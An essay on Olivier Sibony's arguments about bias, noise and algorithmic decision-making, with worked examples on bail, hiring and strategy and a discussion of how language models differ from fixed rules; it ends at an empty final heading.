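# Olivier Sibony on artificial intelligence and the future of human judgement

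## Who Sibony is and how he thinks about error in judgement

Olivier Sibony is a professor of strategy at HEC Paris, a French business school, and writes about how organisations make decisions. He worked at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company from 1991 to 2015 (HEC Paris profile, *Olivier Sibony*), where he became a senior partner and a leader of its global strategy practice (his own page, *About Olivier*). With the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the law professor Cass Sunstein, he wrote *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), a bestseller about why professionals judging the same case so often disagree.

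In an interview with Yeranossian (2026), *Automation Is Not Elimination*, Sibony said that he studies and teaches decision-making, and that the big question to emerge there recently was how AI should change the way people decide and what they should not let it decide. HEC Paris lists his research interests as mental shortcuts and biases in strategic decisions. He therefore approaches AI through the study of human decisions, and his case for algorithms rests on an account of how people go wrong.

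### Bias and noise

A judgement here means an assessment by a human mind on which reasonable people may differ, such as the price of an insurance policy, a prison sentence or a recruiter's score for a candidate. Judgements can go wrong through bias and through noise. In a podcast interview, Social Science Bites' *Olivier Sibony on Decision-Making* (2021), Sibony began with bias, the statistical term for the average error of a set of judgements. If a firm's underwriters (the people who price its policies) charge too much on average, the firm has a bias towards high prices. Noise is the error that usually remains once bias is removed, which he described as "the unwanted variability of errors".

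The word "unwanted" matters in that definition because some disagreement is harmless or even useful. Film critics can disagree without causing a problem, and investors can trade a share because they disagree about it. But two claims adjusters at the same insurance company are supposed to be interchangeable. A customer gets whichever one is free, and has a fair complaint if the other would have paid 50% more.

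Sibony's evidence that this happens comes largely from insurance. He told Social Science Bites that adjusters and their bosses expect two qualified colleagues to differ by around 10 per cent on the same case, and that the hundreds of executives he had asked in other businesses guessed 10 to 15 per cent. The actual differences were as large as 55 per cent. If two quotes average 1,000, a gap of 10 per cent of that average means quotes of 950 and 1,050, while a gap of 55 per cent means 725 and 1,275.

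He found the criminal courts more worrying. When the average sentence is seven years, two judges differ by an average of three and a half years. If that gap is centred on the average, one judge gives a little over five years and the other nearly nine, so much of the sentence depends on which judge hears the case. He also mentioned doctors reading X-rays, professors grading essays and financial professionals making assessments, and said he and his co-authors had found large disagreements everywhere they looked.

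Noise leads institutions to treat similar people differently, which is unfair and damages the institution's credibility. Sibony also argues, less obviously, that noise makes decisions worse overall, because the harm from errors in opposite directions adds up even when the errors themselves average out. An insurer that overprices one policy loses the customer, and if it underprices the next, it also takes on a risk for too little money.

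### The error formula

The usual way to add up such mistakes is the mean squared error. Take the distance between each judgement and the correct value, square it, and average the squares. The result splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgements, which measures how far they scatter around their average. The split works because each person's error is the sum of two gaps, one between the correct value and the group's average, which is the same for everyone, and one between the group's average and that person's judgement. Squaring that sum and averaging it over the group gives the square of the first gap, the average square of the second, and a cross term. The cross term is zero because deviations from an average always add up to zero.

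Suppose the correct price of a policy is 100 and three underwriters say 90, 110 and 130. Their average is 110.

| Price | Error | Squared error | Distance from the average of 110 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | 100 | −20 | 400 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 130 | 30 | 900 | 20 | 400 |
| Average | 10 | about 367 | 0 | about 267 |

The bias is 10, which contributes 100 to the total. The noise is about 16.3, which contributes the other 267. A manager who looked only at the average would see that the team charges 10 too much but miss nearly three quarters of the error.

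Suppose the manager can fix either the bias or the noise, but not both. If every underwriter takes 10 off, the prices become 80, 100 and 120; the bias is gone, but the error is still 267. If they all agree on 110, the bias remains, but the error drops to 100. This is the arithmetic behind Sibony's remark to Social Science Bites that bias and noise are "mathematically equivalent in the effect they have on error". Equal amounts of bias and noise add equally to the error, and this example has more noise than bias.

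The equivalence depends on the choice to square the errors, which gives large errors extra weight. Measured by plain distance, the three underwriters are off by 16.7 on average and the agreed price of 110 is off by 10, so agreement cuts the error by two fifths, compared with nearly three quarters when the errors are squared. Squaring also treats a price that is 10 too high as being as bad as one that is 10 too low, and an insurer may well disagree. The general lesson still holds in this example despite both objections, but the exact trade-off between bias and noise changes.

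The formula is also useful in practice because you can calculate the noise without knowing the correct answer. The last two columns of the table use only the underwriters' own prices. In the same way, you can give ten judges the same robbery file and measure how much their sentences differ, even though nobody can say what the right sentence is. Bias is harder to find because you need an independent standard for the correct answer.

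### What happens when an algorithm takes over

If a rule that always priced this policy at 110 replaced the three underwriters, the error would fall from about 367 to 100, and all of the remaining error would be bias.

An algorithm, in the broad sense that suits Sibony's argument, is any fixed procedure that turns data about a case into a prediction or recommendation. It may be a weighted checklist or a model trained on thousands of past files. Because the procedure is fixed, the same inputs always give the same output. The standard deviation of the outputs for one case is therefore zero, and the noise term drops out of the formula.

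An algorithm trained to reproduce the three underwriters' past prices with the smallest possible squared error will arrive at 110, because that is their average, and the average minimises squared error. Training on people's past judgements tends to remove their noise and keep their bias.

Sibony discussed bias in recruitment in Kienbaum's *On decision-making in HR*, an interview for a consultancy's study of AI and leadership. The interviewers had brought up Amazon's hiring algorithm, which favoured men because the company's past hiring had favoured them. He answered that even a very sexist recruiter will occasionally hire a woman, perhaps because he is in a good mood that day or because she reminds him of his sister. An algorithm that has learned to mimic him will hire a man basically every time. It is "just as biased on average", in Sibony's words, but more reliably so, which makes the bias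 easier to see.

The algorithm's consistency also makes its bias easier to measure. An analyst can run it on a million cases and calculate how strongly it favours men. The recruiter sees perhaps ten people a week, and no company can send the same ten to a hundred other recruiters for comparison. Besides adding to total error, noise therefore makes bias harder to detect, because a biased person can point to the exceptions it produces.

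An algorithm whose scores are "just as biased on average" as a recruiter's can still lead to fewer women being hired. Suppose a woman deserves 75 points and her male rival 70. A recruiter who takes ten points off women on average, but sometimes only two, will sometimes choose her. An algorithm that takes off ten every time gives her 65, so she always loses. Wherever a score feeds a yes-or-no decision, removing the noise without correcting the bias can make things worse for the people the bias disadvantages. The advantage Sibony describes then depends on somebody looking for the bias and correcting it.

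A fixed rule is free from noise only in the sense that it gives identical outputs for identical inputs. If one clerk enters a building's condition as "good" and another enters the same building as "fair", the rule will produce two different prices. The rule also makes mistakes that differ from case to case. It may price one warehouse 10 too high and the next 20 too low, but it will repeat those mistakes each time it prices the same warehouses.

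### Why a language model is different

Sibony made his statement about noise-free algorithms in a January 2022 interview, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. The examples in that interview were credit ratios, bail scores and hiring predictions. The description "noise-free" fits a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions posed in words, less well.

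One reason is that such a model produces its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next piece is, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. A different early pick can lead to a different argument and a different final number, so the same question, word for word, may get one price now and another in five minutes. Operators can reduce the randomness or set the software to always pick the most probable piece. This removes most of the variation between runs, although small differences in how the computers carry out the arithmetic can still change the pick when two pieces are almost equally probable.

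Even with the chance element turned off, a language model's answer can change with the wording of the input. A checklist has the underwriter enter the age of the sprinkler system as a number, whereas a language model takes whatever the underwriter types. If one underwriter writes "an older sprinkler system" and another writes "sprinklers fitted in 1998 and in working order", the model may give two different prices for the same warehouse. The order of the facts can also affect the answer, as can a hint about which answer the underwriter is hoping for.

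In the formula, a language model has its own noise term. Suppose three runs on the policy that should cost 100 give 95, 110 and 125. The bias is 10 again, and the mean squared error is 250, of which 150 is noise. That would be better than the three underwriters and much worse than the fixed rule. These numbers are invented, and how far real answers scatter depends on the model, the settings and the question. A company can measure the scatter as Sibony and his co-authors did with people, by submitting the same case many times, in varied wording, and calculating the standard deviation.

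Averaging can then reduce the noise. If the answers vary independently, the average of nine runs has a third of the noise of a single run. Averaging doesn't change the bias, and averaging nine runs of one wording doesn't reduce the effect of that wording. Averaging also works for human judgements: the mean of the three underwriters' prices is 110, the same as the rule's price. The difference is mostly cost, since nine runs of a model cost far less than nine underwriters.

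### His statements on AI

Sibony wrote his longest treatment of the subject, a French book, with Éric Hazan. Hazan also spent much of his career at McKinsey, where he is now a senior partner emeritus. He co-wrote the firm's reports on the economic potential of generative AI (2023) and on AI and work in Europe (2024). In 2024 he helped found the private equity fund Ardabelle Capital, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Eric Hazan*, and he teaches digital strategy at Sciences Po in Paris.

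The main statements, in order:

- 25 January 2022: the Kienbaum interview on algorithms in hiring, credit and bail. The date comes from Kienbaum's *AI*, the page for the study behind it, which included a survey of 515 people. *Noise* was then his latest book.
- January 2026: Hazan and Sibony (2026), *Faut-il encore décider ?* ("Do we still need to decide?"), with a subtitle about human decision-making in the age of artificial intelligence. It runs to 235 pages and deals with how AI changes decisions and where people should keep the last word. An advance trade listing gave the publication date as 21 January and the title as *Qui doit décider ?* ("Who should decide?").
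- 26 February 2026: an interview in the French weekly *L'Express*, Berbon (2026), *Décider à l'ère de l'IA*. Its headline quotes him as saying that people will have to accept trusting AI. Some models already make better decisions than humans, he argues there, and the difficulty is to know when to delegate and when to stay in charge.
- 19 June 2026: the interview with Yeranossian for PrometAI's series on early careers. He talks mostly about jobs and education, and holds that AI does best on questions that have a correct answer.
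- 14 September 2026: "Giving Humans the Final Say Can Make AI Decisions Worse", an article that appears on HEC Paris' *Articles* page. Where algorithms outperform experts, runs the summary, human oversight may protect legitimacy, or it may bring back the errors that AI was there to correct.

He also gives a talk called "Between AI and intuition: when to trust algorithms", which his agency, Speakers Associates, advertises without a date in *Olivier Sibony*. According to the listing, executives will learn which kinds of decisions algorithms reliably make better than experts, and when an expert's intuition is still useful.

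## Which decisions he would hand to algorithms

Sibony argues for handing decisions to algorithms on the basis of their results. He told Berbon that some models already decide better than people and that he expects such models to become more common. The hard part is knowing when to delegate, which means letting an algorithm's output settle a decision rather than giving that output to a person who then decides.

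Hazan and Sibony's book discusses which decisions to hand to algorithms, and Sibony's interviews offer some working tests. One is whether the question has a correct answer that somebody can check the algorithm's reply against. Another is whether the organisation can say what it wants. He doesn't require people to understand how the machine works, and he told Yeranossian that if people refused to trust things they don't understand, they would still be living in the Stone Age.

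The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), is more cautious. It accepts that people delegate small everyday choices, such as the route to work or the next song, without harm. But on harder questions they may hand over part of the judgement itself and treat the tool as an "oracle", and a human check then helps only if the person can assess the output. The two positions overlap, because a track record can substitute for understanding where the outcomes eventually become known. A bank, for example, can trust a credit model it doesn't understand because it can count the defaults.

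Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, has since published his own book on delegation, *Imperfect Oracle*. Rozenshtein's *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do* lists revolutions, cultural hits and coin flips among the things Sunstein thinks AI can't predict, but Sibony's favourite example is much more predictable than a revolution.

### Bail: a prediction and a choice

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In some places the decision legally depends only on the risk that the defendant will flee, while in others the risk of a new crime also counts. Estimating either risk is a prediction problem, as *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) explains, and the two risks are closely correlated. In *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges’ trustworthiness*, Morin-Martel (2023) writes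 that bail decisions seem especially suitable for algorithms because they involve statistical data that people handle badly.

The best-known test is by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They built an algorithm that used the data judges have at the hearing, such as the current offence and the defendant's criminal record, and asked what would have happened if it had made the decisions.

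That is hard to answer from court records, which show whether a released defendant came back for trial but not what a jailed one would have done. The researchers partly solved this problem by using the differences between judges. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80, and both see similar cases. The algorithm can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. Because all 90 went free, the researchers can count how much crime jailing those ten would have prevented and compare the result with the strict judge's record. Re-ranking every defendant takes more guesswork, because the researchers must estimate how the jailed ones would have behaved.

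In their simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% while jailing the same share of defendants, or cut the jail population by 42.0% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and so did the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. A national dataset gave similar results. The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges were treating meaningless details as informative. This work predates ChatGPT by years and required nothing like a modern language model.

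Sibony uses these results to make a point about goals. Suppose judges jail 300 of every 1,000 defendants and the other 700 commit 100 crimes. (I have made up the baseline, but the percentages are the study's.)

| Policy | People jailed | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Judges decide | 300 | 100 |
| Algorithm, same number jailed | 300 | about 75 |
| Algorithm, same amount of crime | 174 | 100 |

The algorithm ranks the 1,000 defendants by risk, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off above which they go to jail. A higher cut-off means fewer prisoners but more crimes, and data cannot settle how many extra prisoners are worth one crime prevented. Judges make the same trade-off every day, but they never have to write it down. Sibony told Kienbaum that society may also want racial equality among the people it jails, even if that means more crime. The simulation suggests that a court could improve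 on the judges' record on both crime and racial equality, but going further towards equality might mean more crime.

Under Sibony's tests, an algorithm would make only part of the bail decision. Whether a defendant will return to court has a correct answer, even if we don't always learn it, but there is no correct answer to where the cut-off for granting bail should be.

Building an algorithm forces somebody to choose what it should predict, but they may choose badly. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of *Noise* in the *Michigan Law Review*, gives the example of a risk tool that rated Black defendants high risk much more often than white ones. The company behind it answered that its risk levels were equally accurate for both groups. But the tool predicted who was likely to be arrested, and the reviewer argues that it should have predicted who was likely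 to commit a crime. The two predictions differ if the police arrest one group more readily. A court that adopted such a tool could wrongly believe that it had stated its goal clearly.

### What happens when judges can overrule the score

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that would hypothetically replace them. In practice, courts usually give judges an algorithm's recommendation and let them reject it, so the important question is whether judges improve on the recommendation when they reject it.

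Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real bail decisions and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than overriding at random. This is stronger support for Sibony than the simulation, because the judges could use what they saw in the courtroom and the algorithm couldn't.

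One judge in ten did at least as well as the algorithm. Something similar happens in start-up investment. An algorithm outperformed most business angels (private individuals who invest their own money in young companies), but ESCP's *Even when algorithms outperform humans, humans can still make the difference* reports that angels who used their experience to suppress their biases earned better returns than the algorithm. A ban on overrides would lose what such people contribute. They are hard to identify in advance, though, since presumably most of the other judges also thought they had good reasons for their overrides. A court would have to log each judge's overrides and follow the results for long enough to tell skill from luck.

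### Who gets the blame

Sibony himself worries that people who override algorithms face lopsided incentives. If a judge trusts and releases a defendant whom the algorithm rated as high risk, and he commits another crime, the judge will "look like a fool" for ignoring the warning. But if the judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody will see whether that was a mistake, because a man in jail can't show that he would have come back for his trial.

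Lending works the same way. A credit officer who approves a loan against the automatic risk ratios has to answer for it if the borrower defaults. If she refuses a loan that the ratios supported, the interest the bank forgoes never appears in its accounts. Sibony concludes that people who work alongside algorithms become more risk-averse.

A little algebra shows how strong the effect can be. Let *p* be the chance that a released defendant reoffends or flees, *H* the harm if he does, and *J* the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved. A judge who cares only about those harms releases the defendant when

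*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *J*, or *p* < *J* / (*H* + *J*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *H* is 4 and *J* is 1. The judge then releases anyone whose risk is below 20%. If the judge also suffers a personal harm of 5 whenever a released defendant goes wrong, the limit falls to 1 / (4 + 5 + 1), or 10%. Everybody between 10% and 20% now goes to jail, although neither the defendants nor the harm to society has changed.

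I think this argument is right about overrides but incomplete about algorithms. Judges had reason to fear releasing the wrong person before they had risk scores. A high score adds a written warning to the file, which makes it riskier for the judge to release the defendant. But a low score can also protect a judge. If he follows a recommendation to release and the defendant reoffends, he can point to the recommendation, so he risks less blame and may become more lenient. Whether algorithms make judges more cautious overall depends on how often the algorithms recommend release and how much those recommendations protect judges from blame. The finding about the 90% doesn't settle this, because it concerns how accurate the overrides were, not whether they favoured release or detention.

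The evidence that would show a judge is overcautious is the same evidence Kleinberg and colleagues lacked when they tried to grade the judges. Lenders can get some evidence of this kind by approving a small random share of the loans their officers would have refused and seeing how many borrowers repay. Courts can compare strict judges with lenient ones, as the researchers did. Without some check like these, people are held accountable mostly for their visible mistakes.

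By 2026 Sibony was treating accountability as a matter of ethics too. He told Yeranossian that people who use AI must answer for the decisions they make with it and resist the temptation to say that the AI did it. That addresses people who hide behind a recommendation, but it does not correct the lopsided incentives, and may make them worse, if an organisation still notices only the loans that default.

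### Was Amazon's algorithm easy to fix?

Sibony thinks Amazon should have repaired the hiring algorithm that favoured men, because its consistency had made the company's bias visible. He said Amazon scrapped the algorithm because of the scandal, and he called that decision "stupid". He said fixing it would have been "very easy", and certainly easier than fixing the recruiters. Scrapping it returned the decisions to the people whose bias it had learned.

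The *Michigan Law Review* piece is critical of *Noise* but supports his point about the visibility of discrimination. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a class action over discrimination in pay and promotion, partly because the plaintiffs couldn't show statistically that managers had used their discretion in a "common direction". An algorithm that applies one pattern to everybody removes that discretion, and the reviewer suggests that this could make a discriminatory practice easier for courts to recognise.

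Sibony's account of why Amazon gave up is less convincing. Jeffrey Dastin's Reuters story, "Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool That Showed Bias Against Women", appeared on 10 October 2018. Amazon had abandoned the tool before the public heard of it, so the scandal can't have been the reason. Dastin's sources said that engineers had tried the easy fix, editing the program to treat terms such as "women's" neutrally, but could not be sure that it wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. The tool also recommended unqualified people, and executives lost hope in the project.

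Deleting the gender field from hiring data can fail to remove a bias against women. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, the two groups are equally good on average, and past recruiters took ten points off every woman's score. Forty of the women mention a women's organisation on their CVs, and none of the men do. An engineer deletes the gender field and trains a model to predict the old scores using only whether a CV mentions such an organisation.

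The 40 women still lose ten points each, because everybody in their group lost ten. The other 160 applicants include 60 women, so the average penalty in that group is 3.75 points, which the model takes off every applicant in it. The gap between the average woman and the average man falls from 10 points to 2.5. A real CV has many more clues, such as colleges, sports and career breaks. The more reliably these clues together reveal an applicant's gender, the closer the gap gets to the original 10.

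Lawyers call this proxy discrimination. *Noise* says it should be possible in principle to design an algorithm that takes no account of race or gender, but the Michigan reviewer doubts it. The reviewer writes that even when developers edit out a bias during training, it isn't always clear whether they have eliminated it or only hidden it.

A better repair is for the engineer to leave gender in the data during training, so that the model attributes the ten points to gender, and then score every applicant as if they were a man. This closes the gap completely in my example, which supports Sibony, but it works because I stipulated that the two groups were equally good. Amazon would have had to find out how much of the difference in its data was due to prejudice. That required a measure of how good the applicants were, and Amazon had no performance records for the people it had turned down. Cambridge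 Judge Business School's *Human brain vs AI* also describes training algorithms on unbiased data as a significant challenge.

Sibony half concedes this in the same interview. He says that the actual quality of hires is very difficult to measure, and that deciding how much apparent quality to give up for diversity is a very difficult trade-off that can also lead to legal problems. So although the calculations needed to correct an algorithm may be easy, it is hard to choose what the corrected algorithm should aim for. It would have been safer to claim that algorithms are easier to fix than people than that they are "very easy" to fix. His comparison with recruiters still holds, because nobody can retrain a recruiter on corrected data and rerun last year's applications.

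### Two ways to automate hiring

In 2026 Sibony drew a sharper distinction between good and bad uses of AI in recruitment. He thinks a company massively improves its decisions by listing its criteria, ranking them and giving each a weight, even if the resulting algorithm is crude. Most vendors, he says, instead tell companies that they needn't define what they want because the system will work it out from past decisions.

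A company might score two candidates out of 100 on a skills test, a structured interview and relevant experience. Anna has 80, 60 and 70, and Ben has 60, 90 and 80. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, Anna gets 72 and Ben 73. If the company moves ten percentage points of weight from the interview to the test, Anna gets 74 and Ben 70. Managers can and should debate whether the test deserves that much weight, because the choice determines who gets the job. A system that learns from past decisions also has weights of some kind, but nobody in the company chose them.

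Even with stated criteria, somebody still has to score the interview, and that person introduces bias and noise. The criteria let the company see where the bias and noise enter.

Sibony says the best case for the learning system is that it will be cheaper and faster than the gut decisions companies make now, and no worse. Even that is too generous, because a system that copies a biased recruiter's average judgement can leave women worse off than his inconsistent choices did.

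A language model that screens CVs fits neither description very well. If a recruiter asks it for the best ten applicants, nobody has stated any criteria, and the model hasn't learned from that company's past decisions. It relies on associations from its training text, which the company didn't choose and can't easily inspect. If the recruiter supplies weighted criteria and asks for a score on each, the process is more like the one Sibony recommends. By his reasoning, the company would still need to work out those criteria even if it bought a more capable model. The model may still score the same career differently under a different name, which the company can test by submitting identical CVs with only the names changed.

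### What *Noise* passes over

The Michigan reviewer's main complaint is that *Noise* treats AI as a "silver bullet". The book groups simple rules with machine learning as ways to get rid of noise, and the reviewer thinks the two are too different to group together. For example, a programmer can write a program that makes knock-knock jokes by supplying the format and lists of names and punchlines, and will have a good idea of what comes out. A machine-learning system has to find the pattern in existing jokes, and may pick up their accidental features as readily as the format.

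A model that learns from people's decisions can reproduce their faults. A model trained only on the harshest judges' sentences will be consistently harsh. One that follows its data too closely may learn the quirks of particular decisions and repeat them in new cases. Training can also involve chance, so two models built from the same data may disagree. A court using either model would give identical cases the same sentence, but that sentence might depend on which model the court had installed.

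The reviewer also argues that such models may reduce noise but increase bias, and that this contradicts the book's assumption that the two contribute independently to error. I don't think it does, because the error formula adds up whatever bias and noise there are, without implying that reducing one leaves the other unchanged. The practical warning is still sound. An organisation that measures only the reduction in noise could install a worse system and believe it had made an improvement.

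The reviewer also objects that the word "unwanted" in the book's definition of noise leaves open who decides what is unwanted. If some judges are lenient and others average, the reviewer asks, why are the lenient ones the noisy ones? Whoever trains a sentencing model has to choose which sentences it should imitate, and so decides what counts as unwanted for every future defendant.

Sibony's later remarks address some of the reviewer's criticisms. By January 2022 he was saying that all algorithms are biased because their data are, and that using one forces an organisation to choose between goals, which is close to the reviewer's point about sentencing. In 2026 he contrasted using stated criteria with learning from past decisions, which is close to the distinction the reviewer says *Noise* missed. He hasn't explained in these interviews how a company would know that it had removed a bias and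 not just hidden it, or what it should do when two versions of a model give different results for the same person.

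## What he thinks AI can add to strategic decisions

Courts and employers make many bail and hiring decisions, and a court can eventually count how many of the people it released returned for trial. Strategic decisions are rare, high-stakes choices about an organisation's direction. There are few comparable past cases, and people disagree about the goals. A furniture chain, for example, may only once have to decide whether to enter Poland.

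Sibony is sure that AI will revolutionise strategy consulting. But he told Yeranossian that it is "nonsense" to claim, as some people do on LinkedIn, that a five-euro prompt can replace a team of three consultants who cost 100,000. He expects consultants to do some of their analysis faster and to spend the saved time with clients, making sure they understand a recommendation and act on it.

### Questions with a right answer

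Sibony starts from an old saying among psychologists that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Those tests measure how well somebody answers questions that have a correct answer. He argues that AI simulates intelligence in this sense and gives "perfect or increasingly perfect answers" to every such question. It doesn't come up with the question, persuade an organisation that the answer is right, or take responsibility for acting on it.

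Exam results support the first half of this. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) points out that language models had already passed professional-level exams in fields like medicine, psychology and law. Models have improved a great deal since then.

"Every" question is too strong, though. *Travailler avec l'IA, décider entre humains* (Barféty, 2026), a report drawing on the experiences of 63 managers in France, describes confident false answers as a built-in property of language models rather than a bug. A model predicts probable text, which isn't guaranteed to be true.

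How much this matters depends on whether a model guesses or declines when it lacks the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If it guesses wrongly on 18 of the other 30 and declines the remaining 12, about one in five of its answers is wrong. If it guesses wrongly on only one of the 30 and declines the other 29, one in 71 is wrong.

Unlike an examiner, a manager who asks a model how much Polish households spend on furniture usually has no list of correct answers to check against, and the 18 wrong answers look just like the 70 right ones. So even when a question has a correct answer, a company is protected only if somebody checks the model's answer.

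### Entering a new market

Suppose a French furniture chain is considering Poland, where people spend €200 million a year on the kind of furniture it sells. Entering would cost €4 million up front and €1.8 million a year in fixed costs, and the chain keeps 30 cents of every euro of sales after paying for the goods. (All these figures are invented.) If *s* is its share of the market, its result over five years, ignoring interest, is

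result = 5 × (0.3 × 200 × *s* − 1.8) − 4, in millions of euros.

The chain makes €2 million with 5% of the market, breaks even at about 4.3%, and loses the whole €4 million with 3%.

| Part of the decision | Can anybody check the answer? | What a language model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Market size, rents, wages, import rules | Yes, against records and quotes | Replace much of an analyst's work, if somebody checks the sources |
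| The share the chain will win | Only later, and only if it enters | Inform the decision with scenarios and a range of estimates |
| How large a loss to accept | No | Show what each possible loss would do to the company's finances |
| Why the chain wants to expand abroad | No | Suggest reasons and objections |

A model can mislead people even in the first row. If its guess for the market size is €250 million and the chain expects a 4% share, the formula gives a profit of €2 million, but with the true market size, the same share gives a loss of €1 million.

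The share itself is a forecast. Joshua Gans, in *AI as strategist*, gives a similar example of a global retailer that may expand into a new region. He would let AI plan how much stock each shop needs, because it can use past sales, weather and local events, and the shop managers will see whether its forecasts work. He would leave people to judge whether the brand suits the local culture, with AI supplying data on demographics and social media.

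Suppose the chain estimates a 40% chance of a 3% share, a 40% chance of a 5% share and a 20% chance of an 8% share. These would bring a loss of €4 million, a profit of €2 million and a profit of €11 million respectively, so the expected profit is €1.4 million. A group with €500 million in the bank could reasonably go ahead, while a family firm with €5 million could reasonably decide not to, because it would have a 40% chance of losing most of its money. The forecast is the same for both, and neither could determine from more data how much risk it should be willing to take.

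As a consultant, Sibony used to offer clients profitable, low-risk projects, and many executives turned them down because the savings meant laying people off. His calculations may well have been right, but they left out something the executives cared about.

A model can leave out the same sort of thing. Barféty retells an executive's story about his son, a soldier who had used AI to compare weapons. The technical comparison was excellent, but the son's superior saw at once that it left out reliability, the most important criterion for that mission. Similarly, a model could compare Poland with Spain accurately on 20 points but leave out the founder's main reason for expanding, which is to survive a recession in France.

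There is some evidence that such advisers have misled people. A speaker in an MIT Sloan Management Review interview recalled that generative AI did less well on a question about how a company should enter a market in South-East Asia, and that people relied on it too much. Barféty cites a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants with AI did some tasks 25% faster and 40% better than consultants without it, but did worse on others by 19 percentage points. Today's models are far stronger, so those figures are a poor guide to how often a model now gets such a question wrong. But overreliance may not have fallen along with the errors, because people have less reason to check an adviser that is nearly always right.

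### Models that write and judge business plans

Csaszar and colleagues ran an early test of whether language models can write a strategy. They randomly picked ten business plans submitted to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and mentoring. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. For each plan, they gave GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest: the solution, the market and the way to reach customers.

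In February 2024, 250 people with investing experience each rated all ten businesses. For each business they saw either the entrepreneur's plan or the model's, without a label. The researchers had used a language model to correct the spelling and grammar of the entrepreneurs' plans, so that errors wouldn't decide which plan was rated higher.

The investors recommended 57% of the entrepreneurs' plans for the accelerator and about 62% of the model's. Their stated likelihood of investing was about 47 out of 100 for the entrepreneurs' plans and 49 for the model's. The model's plans scored clearly higher, by 0.29 standard deviations, than the weaker half of the entrepreneurs' plans, which the accelerator had rejected, but no higher than the half it had accepted.

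GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would presumably write better plans. But even with one, the test would have begun after the step that Sibony reserves for people, because the entrepreneurs had already found the problem. The experiment also measured which plans investors liked rather than which businesses would have made money.

In the second study, Csaszar and colleagues had the model score 138 plans from a business-school competition on the judges' own criteria, and averaged three runs. The correlation between its scores and the judges' was 0.52, which means the model's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the judges' scores.

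Noise among the judges limits how far above a quarter the figure could go. Only three to five judges scored each plan, and another panel would have given somewhat different scores. If the average scores of two such panels had a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), even a perfect prediction of what judges think in general could reach a correlation of only √0.6, or about 0.77, with one panel's scores. The model came closest to the judges on the plans' financials, at 0.57, and was furthest from them on how innovative the idea was, at 0.21.

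Doshi and colleagues followed this up in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions* (2025), which compared how language models and human experts ranked business models. Single evaluations by AI were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined evaluations from several language models and prompts, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'. The error formula predicts this improvement if much of the error in single evaluations was noise. As in the earlier study, though, the researchers judged the AI rankings against expert opinion, and experts can all be wrong about a new business in the same way.

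### Theories that past data do not contain

Strategy researchers disagree about whether better models will get past this problem. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) collects short essays in which some of them set out their positions. Csaszar thinks better models will succeed if people make strategy easier to check. A program can learn chess because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but strategy has no such clear result to learn from. He proposes tests such as forecasting how share prices will react to a company's announcement or how a product launch will turn out.

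In Sibony's terms, Csaszar wants to turn more of strategy into questions that have a right answer. That looks feasible for some of it. But a share price in the week of an announcement reflects what investors expect, and a company with an unusual plan may need years to prove them wrong.

Csaszar imagines a system in which, over many rounds, one AI agent proposes a plan, another criticizes it, and others play competitors and customers. Much of the advantage would come from examining millions of combinations of markets and business models, even if the system judged each one only roughly.

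Teppo Felin, in the same collection, answers no. He objects to the idea that we should "replace humans by algorithms whenever possible", which he quotes from Daniel Kahneman, Sibony's co-author on *Noise*. Felin argues that AI learns patterns from the past, while a strategist needs a theory of what would cause a possible future. In his thought experiment, a language model trained in 1633 on all the scientific writing up to then would answer that Galileo was wrong to think the Earth goes round the Sun. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper about which strategic tasks suit language models, makes the related argument that the models' strengths and weaknesses both come from their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data.

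Csaszar replies that people, too, learn only from past experience. He adds that AI needn't think as people do to get good results, just as an aeroplane needn't flap its wings to fly. Felin's example is a stronger argument against using AI to judge ideas than against using it to generate them. A model trained on the books of 1633 could have set out the case for a moving Earth, because Copernicus had published it 90 years earlier. But if the model scored ideas by how well they fitted accepted opinion, it would have ranked that case low, as would most human experts of the time.

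Venture capital is a modern example. According to HEC Paris's summary of a study by Maxime Bonelli, who did his doctorate there, AI makes venture investors more efficient but reduces funding for novel, high-impact innovations. One likely reason is that an algorithm learns from start-ups whose fate is already known, and a novel company resembles few of them.

This matters because a few successes can make up most of an investor's returns. Suppose one fund puts €1 million into each of ten familiar businesses. Six double the investment and four fail, so the fund gets €12 million back. Another fund puts the same amount into each of ten strange businesses. Nine fail and one returns 20 times the investment, so this fund gets €20 million back with only one winner. A court wants an algorithm that is right about most defendants, but an investor, or a company looking for a strategy its rivals have missed,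 may need to be right about one case that looks wrong to everybody else.

### The parts he reserves for people

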